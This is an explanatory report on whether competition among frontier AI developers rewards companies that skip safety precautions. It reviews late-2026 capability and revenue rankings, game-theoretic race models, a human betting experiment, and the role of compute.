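# Whether leadership in AI goes to risk-takers or to those with the most resources and talent

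## The claim that the least cautious developer wins

A small group of companies builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and xAI (now part of SpaceX), Meta and several Chinese companies follow some months behind. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached.

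Frontier developers also take precautions, meaning steps that reduce harm but lower sales or use up time, money or compute (the computing capacity used to train models, run experiments and serve customers). Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, delaying the release, and blocking requests for help with a cyberattack. A familiar worry is that the developer most willing to skip precautions will move fastest and win, and that everyone else will have to copy it or fall behind. This worry combines the claim that the least cautious company wins with the claim that a careless rival makes every company less careful. Either claim could be true without the other.

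### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the claim that the least cautious company wins looks like this:

1. Developers differ in risk acceptance, that is, in how willing they are to skip or shorten precautions, and the differences last.
2. Skipping precautions makes a developer's models more capable, and the gain is large beside what the developer gets from compute, money, researchers and data.
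3. The gain in capability turns into market leadership, meaning the largest revenue or share of paying customers.
4. The harms that result do not fall heavily enough on the developer to cancel the gain.

If all four are true, competition favors the least cautious developer.

Cutting tests short saves time, but that time decides who leads only if it outweighs rivals' advantages, such as an existing lead, more compute or better talent. Suppose a developer saves three weeks this way. That would put it ahead of a rival with a two-week lead, but would matter very little against one that is four months ahead and has twice the compute. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranked Google first among the big American developers for compute and Anthropic first for talent.

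The other premises can fail too. A company that is reckless one year and careful the next may not have time to benefit from its recklessness, so it matters whether companies' independent safety ratings stay stable. Customers may prefer a cheaper or more reliable model to the most capable one. If a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, the hospital bears most of the cost unless courts, regulators or the developer's own customers shift some of it to the developer. Formal race models express parts of this argument as equations, usually letting each competitor trade safety for speed.

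*The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, as saying of military AI that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what people want from an AI system and what it does. Hegseth was talking about weapons and countries, but he used the same reasoning, that whoever tolerates more risk moves faster and that moving faster decides who wins.

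People who fear that the least cautious developer will win often accept much of the reasoning behind that claim. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that trying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules governing them. Their argument is about the United States and China, and it does not automatically apply to companies. A government can loosen the rules for every developer in its territory at once, while a company decides only for itself and answers to customers and courts in a way that a superpower does not.

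The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt this claim and think there is much less to win than the racers suppose. AI has no finish line, they argue, and knowledge about how to build it leaks quickly through papers, products and departing staff. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept quiet about the method. Its existence showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. AI products also show few network effects (where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, as telephones do), so an early lead does little to lock customers in.

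Arbel and Tokson allow that a lead might last if an AI system were good enough to improve itself, because its advantage could compound. They doubt it would, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the limits. The two camps seem to disagree mainly on this point. Someone who expects self-improving AI soon will think a few weeks' lead could be worth a great deal of risk, while someone who expects rivals to catch up every few months will not. The camps hardly disagree about safety itself. Arbel and Tokson also say that racing erodes it, either because the pressure is real or because companies can use the race as "a convenient alibi" for neglecting it.

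### Three things that people call risk-taking

The word "risk" is ambiguous here because AI companies take different kinds of risk. The argument is about companies that skip precautions. Companies also take financial risks when they commit money, often borrowed, to data centers before they have the revenue to pay for them. FutureSearch listed Meta's plan to spend more than $40 billion on capital projects in 2026 and doubted that it would pay off, because Meta's earlier spending had not paid off for its Llama 4 model.

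Companies can also take legal risks, by breaking the law or testing its limits. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can be an example. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's published figures of more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

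Financial bets, illegal copying and skipped safety testing need separate treatment because they can harm different people. A failed bet on data centers hurts shareholders and lenders first, so the company has an obvious reason to be careful. Illegal copying hurts a competitor, who can sue. Skipped safety testing may hurt strangers who never dealt with the company, so the premise that the harms fall on others is most plausible there. Success with one kind of risk is also weak evidence that another kind helps. If a company borrows heavily, builds the largest data center in the world and takes the lead, its bet on compute has succeeded, but that doesn't show whether it would have done worse with longer safety tests.

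### Setting the pace without winning

A company can make its rivals hurry without being ahead of them, as DeepSeek did with R1. R1 is an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek published its parameters so that anyone can run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the best proprietary models on the day it came out. Meta, a far larger company, still reportedly set up war rooms of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Nothing in this episode shows that DeepSeek was careless.

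Something similar happened in July 2026 when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), and beat the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites). Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, put Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its general index, at roughly a third of the cost per task. Axios added that some overseas models may have fewer guardrails than American ones. If Kimi K3 is one of them, a rival this close and this much cheaper could pressure the leaders to relax their precautions even if it never overtook them.

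Economists would distinguish two ways an industry can become less careful. In selection, careless companies grow and careful ones shrink, though no company changes its conduct. In adaptation, the same companies remain but become less careful in response to their rivals. The claim that the least cautious developer wins is about selection, so if it is true, market share and talent should drift toward careless companies. The claim that a careless rival hurries everyone is about adaptation. If it is true, the same companies should stay on top while their testing periods get shorter.

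Selection for carelessness requires lasting differences between companies, but adaptation reduces those differences as companies copy their less cautious rivals. If every developer fully matched the least cautious one, carelessness would give nobody an edge, and leadership would go to whoever had the most compute or the best researchers. So an industry could become considerably more dangerous without the least cautious company gaining an advantage.

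The best testimony that companies adapt to competitive pressure comes from their own employees. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the development of AI. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier together. The signatories know the pressure first-hand, which gives their testimony considerable weight, but they also have some interest in describing it as irresistible, because that would excuse any shortcuts their own companies take. Leaders of several of the strongest companies signed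 the statement and describe themselves as stuck, but it contains no claim that the least cautious company comes out ahead.

### How to measure who is ahead

Being ahead in capability means having the strongest model, usually measured by an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and a general category covering knowledge and reasoning.

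Scores like these are less precise than they look. On Epoch's index, Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 scored 155.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from a month earlier, scored 157.7, but the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide or more, so either model could be ahead. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. One likely reason is that 60% of the new index rests on private tests or hidden answers, which developers cannot train their models to pass.

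Precautions can also lower a score directly. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark named GDPx, which covers fields such as chip design, biology, finance and cybersecurity. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, sometimes stop models from OpenAI and Anthropic from attempting the biology and cybersecurity tasks. A blocked task counts as a failure. The paper also includes a second ranking without those fields and describes both rankings as defensible. This complicates the claim that the least cautious developer wins, since a careful developer may look less capable than it is when its filters block tasks.

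Months are easier to interpret than points. Raschka measures the lag by counting the days between a public proprietary model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026 onward, and by 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points should be nearly seven months. The mismatch probably arises because the top score rises in jumps. If a closed model raised the top score from 150 to 158 four months ago, an open model that scores 151 today is only four months behind, even though it trails by seven points. Neither method counts models that companies have built but not yet released.

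Measuring market leadership requires other numbers. Revenue is the total that customers spend, and a few very large customers can account for most of it. The share of firms that pay for a developer's models shows how widely firms use them, but it counts a firm that spends a thousand dollars the same as one that spends a hundred million, and it counts a firm that buys from two developers once for each.

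### The order in late 2026

With those warnings, the capability ranking at the end of 2026 is fairly clear at the top but unclear in the middle. The table shows how far each developer is behind the leader, where a dated figure exists.

| Developer and model | Distance from the leader | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Leads, with a score of 368 | December 3, Raschka |
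| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 1 point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | October 27, Artificial Analysis |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 8 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 | October 27, Artificial Analysis |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 93 days | December 3, Raschka |
| Amazon, Ergo (open-weight) | 177 days | December 3, Raschka |

Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough that which one leads depends on the test. On GDPx in late November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%.

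Google is third by a clear margin. It was presumably less than about two months behind in early November, because it scored 50 in the October ranking, above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46, and Raschka counts Kimi as 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Google released stronger models in November, but the best of them on GDPx, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, below the 12% that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached at the start of the month. Kan and colleagues, who had predicted the demise of Google's effort earlier in the year, now admit they were wrong but still rate Google "decisively behind" the top two.

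Below Google the order changes quickly. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed it level with OpenAI's best model of the time and a point behind Claude Fable 5, which was then about two months old. By late October Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Google next at 50, so any xAI or Meta model in that ranking scored 50 or lower. (The index had changed in between, so it is fair to compare the places but not the scores.)

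Meta's proprietary models are probably closer to the frontier than its open-weight ones. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described the company as trying to put pressure on frontier developers with cheap models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Meta's Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model in mid-October, though still behind the Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo had passed it by December, and since Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, Meta's open model must be at least that far behind. Muse Wonder Full, one of the proprietary models, led all other models in October on a test of reading professional documents.

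Anthropic's revenue stands out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put its annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and attributed this to coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. Annual recurring revenue projects the current rate of sales over a year, so it is not money already earned. Estimates vary, and Cloutier and colleagues accuse other analysts of inflating theirs. Direct comparison with Google or Meta is difficult in any case, because both sell AI inside much larger advertising or cloud businesses.

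The developer of the strongest model does not necessarily earn the most money either. In the October tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 and cost about an eighth as much per task. For ordinary work, the cheaper model may well be the better purchase.

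## When competition favors risk-takers: the formal models

Skipping precautions helps a developer win only if it speeds up development enough and rivals don't respond by skipping theirs. Economists and game theorists have built models that quantify both conditions. These models are far simpler than the AI industry and can't settle what is happening in it, but they show which assumptions are needed to justify the worry that the least cautious developer will win.

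### A race between skill and caution

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for everything that makes it good at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams never finish.

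A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Safety runs only from 0 to 1, so dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. That point equals the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ = 1, but only a tenth of the gap if μ = 10. So μ measures how much skill and resources matter compared with risk-taking, and the argument's second premise, that skipping precautions gains a lot, requires a low μ.

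Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. That equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Then all n teams choose the same s. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting somebody else win, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

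s = μ/(en).

With three teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, every team chooses a safety level of one third. Once μ reaches en, all of them are completely safe.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It wins if the other n − 1 teams are all weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain and cost in the same way gives

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to the maximum of 1. Stronger teams are therefore safer. A strong team expects to win anyway, so cutting corners mostly makes its own victory more dangerous, while a weak team rarely wins and has little to lose from a cut.

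If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and its AI then succeeds with about that probability. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The rival is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

s = Δ/e.

This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without tempting the rival to overtake. When Δ is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

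To get the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With three teams and e = 1, their formulas give:

| μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.14 |

Risk falls in every column as skill and resources come to matter more, but it falls most slowly when teams know each other's capabilities. The danger then comes from two strong teams having similar capabilities, which still happens fairly often at μ = 10. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires all three teams to be weak at once.

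Suppose e = 1, all capabilities are public, and the best two teams have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, equal to the gap between them. Its score is then 1.6, which the rival can match only by dropping every precaution. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader's capability were 2.5, the gap would be 0.9 and the chance of disaster 10%, because the larger lead would let the leader take more precautions even though the rival is no more responsible.

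People usually cite this model, correctly, as a demonstration of a race to the bottom, but they usually miss that the most capable team wins in all three cases. If teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they are all equally safe and capability decides the winner. If teams know only their own capability, the strongest team wins and no other team is more cautious. If all capabilities are public, a close rival's willingness to cut safety pushes the leader to cut it too, but only as much as it must to stay ahead, and the rival is less cautious and loses. So the model supports the claim that a careless rival makes others less careful, but not the claim that the least cautious team wins.

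That result assumes that all the teams have the same enmity and respond perfectly to each other, so no team is reckless by temperament. Suppose instead that one of three teams drops every precaution while the other two stay completely safe and don't react. The reckless team always wins at μ = 1, wins 65% of the time at μ = 3, and wins 43% of the time at μ = 10, compared with 33% if it were as careful as the others. Recklessness therefore helps when rivals don't react, but not very much at μ = 10.

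The AI industry is probably closest to the case where teams know each other's capabilities, since developers publish their models' scores and test each other's products. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so in the model, whichever one leads has little room for precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information is generally dangerous, with exceptions when both μ and e are low. But Emery-Xu, using a different model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finds that public information is on balance less risky than private information, except when a small advantage almost guarantees victory. In that model, rivals compete less if public information reveals that they are far apart, but they cut safety drastically if it reveals that they are close.

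### One reckless rival, or many rivals

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drops the assumption that only one team finishes. Every player brings a product to market and chooses how loosely to restrain it, a number x. A higher x makes the product stronger, but if any player's x exceeds an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits everyone. Otherwise, a player's chance of winning the prize (or its share of the prize) is its xᵅ divided by the sum of all players' xᵅ. The exponent α measures how much a small advantage matters. When α is close to zero, all players have nearly the same chance, and when it is very large, the strongest product almost always wins.

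Since the loosest player alone determines the risk, any more careful player can relax to the same level without adding danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. Everyone therefore ends up equally loose. How loose depends only on the player who values winning most, because that player would be the first to break a more careful arrangement. That player gains no advantage from its recklessness, since each of N players at the same level wins with probability 1/N. In this model, players adapt to competition by taking more risk, but competition does not select for risk-takers.

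In Polborn's example, risk rises steadily with x. If there are two players and the more reckless one values victory only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% when α = 3 and about 42% when α = 30. These figures are for the safest outcome the players can sustain. There is also an equilibrium in which every player drops all restraint, because no single player can then reduce the risk by being careful.

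Adding players reduces the risk in this model. With α = 30 and ten players, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 21%, because being slightly less cautious is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. In Armstrong's model, adding teams generally increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak, risk-taking team wins.

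A newer paper that Polborn co-wrote, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports Armstrong on this. In its model, companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts it toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in "doom", the paper's term for an existential catastrophe. The result seems to differ from that of Polborn's earlier model because there restraint only reduces competitive strength, while here resources spent on safety can't also go to speed. The effect of the number of competitors is therefore a fragile result that can't support much of a conclusion in either direction.

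The paper also identifies a critical market size. Once an industry has more companies than this, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gets a similar result from the timing of deployment. The shared danger appears in every player's payoff whoever moves first, so it cancels out of the decision about when to move, and even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters nobody.

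In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom depends on how many companies are competing. Extra resources lower that chance when the industry is below the critical market size, because richer companies can increase both safety and speed, but raise it in a more crowded industry. If this is right, the leaders in a concentrated industry of wealthy companies could be both the best-funded and fairly careful.

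UChicago Harris reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Making that commitment convincing is difficult. Another approach is to reduce the reward for winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models companies that promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. It finds that companies benefit from joining such an agreement in a wide range of circumstances, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous.

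### When the unsafe player does win

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the least cautious player can win outright. Two players compete over many rounds, each acting safely or unsafely in every round. Acting safely costs c and moves a player forward at speed 1, while acting unsafely costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. In each round the players share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first also collects a large prize, B.

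Unsafe players face two risks. They may suffer a disaster of their own and lose everything, which becomes more likely the more often they act unsafely. They may also be found out, with probability p in each round, and then nobody uses their product and they earn nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues mostly use c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5. With these values, and leaving out disasters and the final prize, a player earns the following in each round:

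| | Rival acts safely | Rival acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Player acts safely | 1 | 0.6 + 2.4p |
| Player acts unsafely | 2.4(1 − p) | 2(1 − p²) |

Two safe players each get half of a market worth 4 and pay 1 for safety, which leaves each with 1. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets 1.5/2.5 of the market, or 2.4, unless it is caught. If nobody is ever caught, a player earns more by acting unsafely, getting 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

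If the final prize is so far away that the payoffs from individual rounds matter more, detection can reverse this. Against a safe rival, acting unsafely earns less than acting safely when 2.4(1 − p) falls below 1, which happens at a detection probability p of about 0.58. Against an unsafe rival, the two options earn the same when 2(1 − p²) = 0.6 + 2.4p, at about 0.43. Han and colleagues then consider a large population of players who copy whoever is doing better. In that population, safe play has the advantage if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires a detection probability of about 0.49. The risk of disaster lowers these thresholds. If an always-unsafe player has a 40% chance of losing everything, the 0.58 threshold drops to about 0.31.

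A player can gain by acting unsafely and still end up behind a safe rival. If the probability of being caught, p, is 0.5, a player facing a safe rival earns 1 by staying safe and 1.2 by acting unsafely. But if it acts unsafely, the rival earns 1.8, because the rival gets all the customers whenever the unsafe player is caught. The unsafe player falls behind once p exceeds 0.375, so when p is between 0.375 and 0.58, a company has a reason to act unsafely even though it will earn less than its safe competitor. Whether real AI companies face similar odds depends on what past incidents have cost them.

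Detection hardly matters if the prize is close and very large. A player who is caught loses one round's income but can still finish first and collect B, so an unsafe player always beats a safe one unless disaster strikes. Safe behavior spreads through the population only if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% when s = 1.5. Yet the players as a group would be better off acting safely whenever that chance exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33%. The paper calls the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone. With five teams instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

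This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that the least cautious developer wins. But it assumes the players are identical in every other respect, including compute and the quality of their researchers, so only carelessness can make one faster than another. It resembles Armstrong's model with μ close to zero, where the only equilibrium is for everyone to abandon safety. If a careful company could go 50% faster than its rival for another reason, such as a bigger data center, the unsafe player's speed advantage would disappear.

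### Playing the race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a version of this game. Each participant acted as a company competing against one other participant. Of the 471 people recruited online, 338 remained in the main analysis.

A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. The payoffs in each round were those in the table above with p = 0, so nobody could be caught. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds. Only the winner could suffer a setback (both players could if they tied), and a setback wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The probability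 of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had acted unsafely, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held up. Participants chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play. After seeing these results, the researchers added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference.

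The rules reward being slightly less careful than a rival but punish being much less careful, which may explain why a 90% risk didn't frighten people more. In a nine-round race against somebody who always acts safely, a player who also stays safe throughout ties and earns 59 points. A player who acts unsafely just once has only a 10% chance of a setback, wins by half a step, and earns about 99 points on average. Acting unsafely in all nine rounds would earn only about 12.

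The more interesting findings came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their registered predictions had failed. The most solid is that participants copied each other. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds that a participant would act unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Participants who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

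The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind did choose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. But in the regressions this shows up mainly after rounds in which both players had acted safely, and even there it is only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just acted unsafely, the estimates point slightly the other way. The rules do give people who are behind a reason to take risks, because the loser of the race can't suffer a setback, so the extra risk can hurt them only if they win.

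Winners were also somewhat less safe than losers, but this isn't direct evidence that carelessness wins, because the rules guaranteed it. Everyone started level and could gain extra steps only through unsafe choices, not through better engineers, so whoever won a race without a tie must have acted unsafely more often.

An online game lasting about twenty minutes is weak evidence about large companies, and its risks fell only on the players who took them. Still, it bears on the argument's first premise, that developers have lasting differences in how much risk they accept. Players' measured appetite for gambling had no detectable effect on their choices, while their opponent's last move had a large one. If companies are similar, a developer's precautions will reflect its rivals' recent conduct more than its own character.

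### Winner-take-all contests and shared markets

Economists have studied the more general question of whether only risk-takers survive competition for decades. A long-standing conjecture was that this happens in winner-take-all contests such as patent races. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) tested it in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, using a model in which each player inherits a fixed gamble from its parent. Players meet in groups, and only the player with the best result has offspring, who all inherit its gamble.

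The conjecture fails in small groups. Suppose a cautious player always gets 1. A bold player gets 1.5 with probability two thirds and otherwise nothing. A long-shot player gets 2.5 with probability one third and otherwise 0.25. All three average 1 and differ only in risk. When players compete in pairs, the bold player beats the cautious one two times out of three, so bold players spread. But the long-shot player loses to the cautious one two times out of three, so cautious players take over a population containing only those two types.

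Larger groups favor long shots. One long-shot player in a group with nine cautious ones wins a third of the time, over three times its fair share. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that when groups are large enough, selection favors whichever gamble offers the best chance of extremely good results, however bad its ordinary results are. The result is weaker if the whole population plays in a single contest, where a better chance of extremely good results isn't always enough. The frontier of AI has only a handful of serious contestants, so the finding for small groups may be more relevant.

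In this model, risk means the chance that a player's own result turns out badly. Skipping a safety test is that kind of gamble only if the developer suffers when something goes wrong. If the harm falls entirely on others, skipping the test simply improves the developer's own results, and Dekel and Scotchmer show that competition selects such an option in groups of any size. Competition can therefore select against skipping the test only if the developer bears some of the harm.

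Financial markets work differently, since investors don't need to come first to survive. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) review research on which investors survive, including their own 1992 result. If one investor's rule for saving and investing gives their share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate, that investor eventually owns everything. This is close to the Kelly rule from gambling theory, which is to choose the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets.

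For example, suppose a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. The Kelly rule says to stake 20% of one's wealth each time. After 100 bets with the expected 60 wins and 40 losses, a gambler who follows the rule has about 7.5 times the original sum, while one who stakes half each time has about 3% of it left. Staking half has the higher average return, but that average comes from a few very lucky runs, and most gamblers who bet this way lose most of their money. A gambler who never bets keeps the original sum and also falls behind the Kelly gambler. In a market that works like this, competitors that risk too little or too much tend to fall behind.

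Asset markets are more complicated, because the investors' own trades set the odds. Blume and Easley later showed that when investors can insure against every possible outcome, survival depends on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their attitudes to risk. They also discuss Dutta and Radner's finding that companies that maximize expected profit are not the most likely to survive, because they pay out so much to their owners that a long enough run of losses bankrupts them.

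Dekel and Scotchmer's result differs from Blume and Easley's because the prize depends on performance in different ways. In a winner-take-all contest, only first place wins anything, so a player who is likely to lose anyway may as well gamble, and with enough contestants this favors extreme risks. In a shared market, gains are proportional to performance and carry over from one period to the next, so a large loss does lasting damage. The same contrast appears in the race models. Polborn's α measures how much of the prize goes to the strongest product, and Han's unsafe players thrive when one big prize outweighs the income from each round.

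Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line, which amounts to claiming that the industry is a shared market. At the end of 2026 it mostly looks like one, with several developers selling to the same customers and none close to taking the whole market. Arbel and Tokson allow one exception, AI that improves itself, which would bring the industry closer to a winner-take-all contest.

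## How far compute and capital decide who leads

In Armstrong's race model, the more teams differ in skill and resources, the less a team gains by dropping precautions. Compute is the resource that outsiders can estimate best. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 103,000 units at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later.

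### How compute becomes capability

Frontier developers use compute to run experiments that show which methods work, to do the final training runs for the models they release, and to serve customers, whose payments help buy more compute. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and development (R&D), which includes both experiments and final training runs.

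Most public discussion has been about the final training run, partly because of a scaling law that a team at OpenAI found in 2020. The team included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who later co-founded Anthropic. They found that each tenfold increase in training compute cut a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, by roughly a tenth. The pattern was regular enough for developers to plan much larger runs with some confidence in the result. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

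The size of the final training run became a poorer guide to capability once developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and whatever earns a good score is strengthened. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models by their pretraining loss, the loss before that stage. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while the company's yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

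In a December 2026 post, Kaplan makes two claims that seem to conflict. The first is that recent growth in capability has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that yield the same capability from less compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The second claim is that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

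Better methods come out of experiments, and experiments use most of the R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and put only about 10% of it into the final runs of models it released. The shares were 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had just gone public. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably take a somewhat larger share of the actual operations because experiments leave chips idle more often.

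Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they all ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take between three days and a week. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently and would take longer, but a company with that many chips could still do many such runs a year. More compute lets it test more ideas, even if its final runs don't get bigger.

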